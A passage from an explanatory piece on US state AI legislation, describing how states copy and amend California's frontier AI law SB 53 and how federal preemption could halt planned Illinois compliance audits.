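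Repealing a provision in one state also leaves the copies in other states unchanged. California has repealed its three-hour reminder for minors, but Oregon, Idaho and Nebraska will begin enforcing theirs in 2027. To follow California, someone in each of those legislatures would have to notice the change and sponsor a bill.

So far, states have improved the frontier laws they copied. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, which Bores cited as proof that SB 53 was "merely a first step". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) had pointed out that California has no systematic way to verify whether companies comply. Illinois then addressed this flaw with audits that begin in 2028. Federal preemption could end this process. If Congress made California's version the national maximum before 2028, the Illinois audits would never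 begin.
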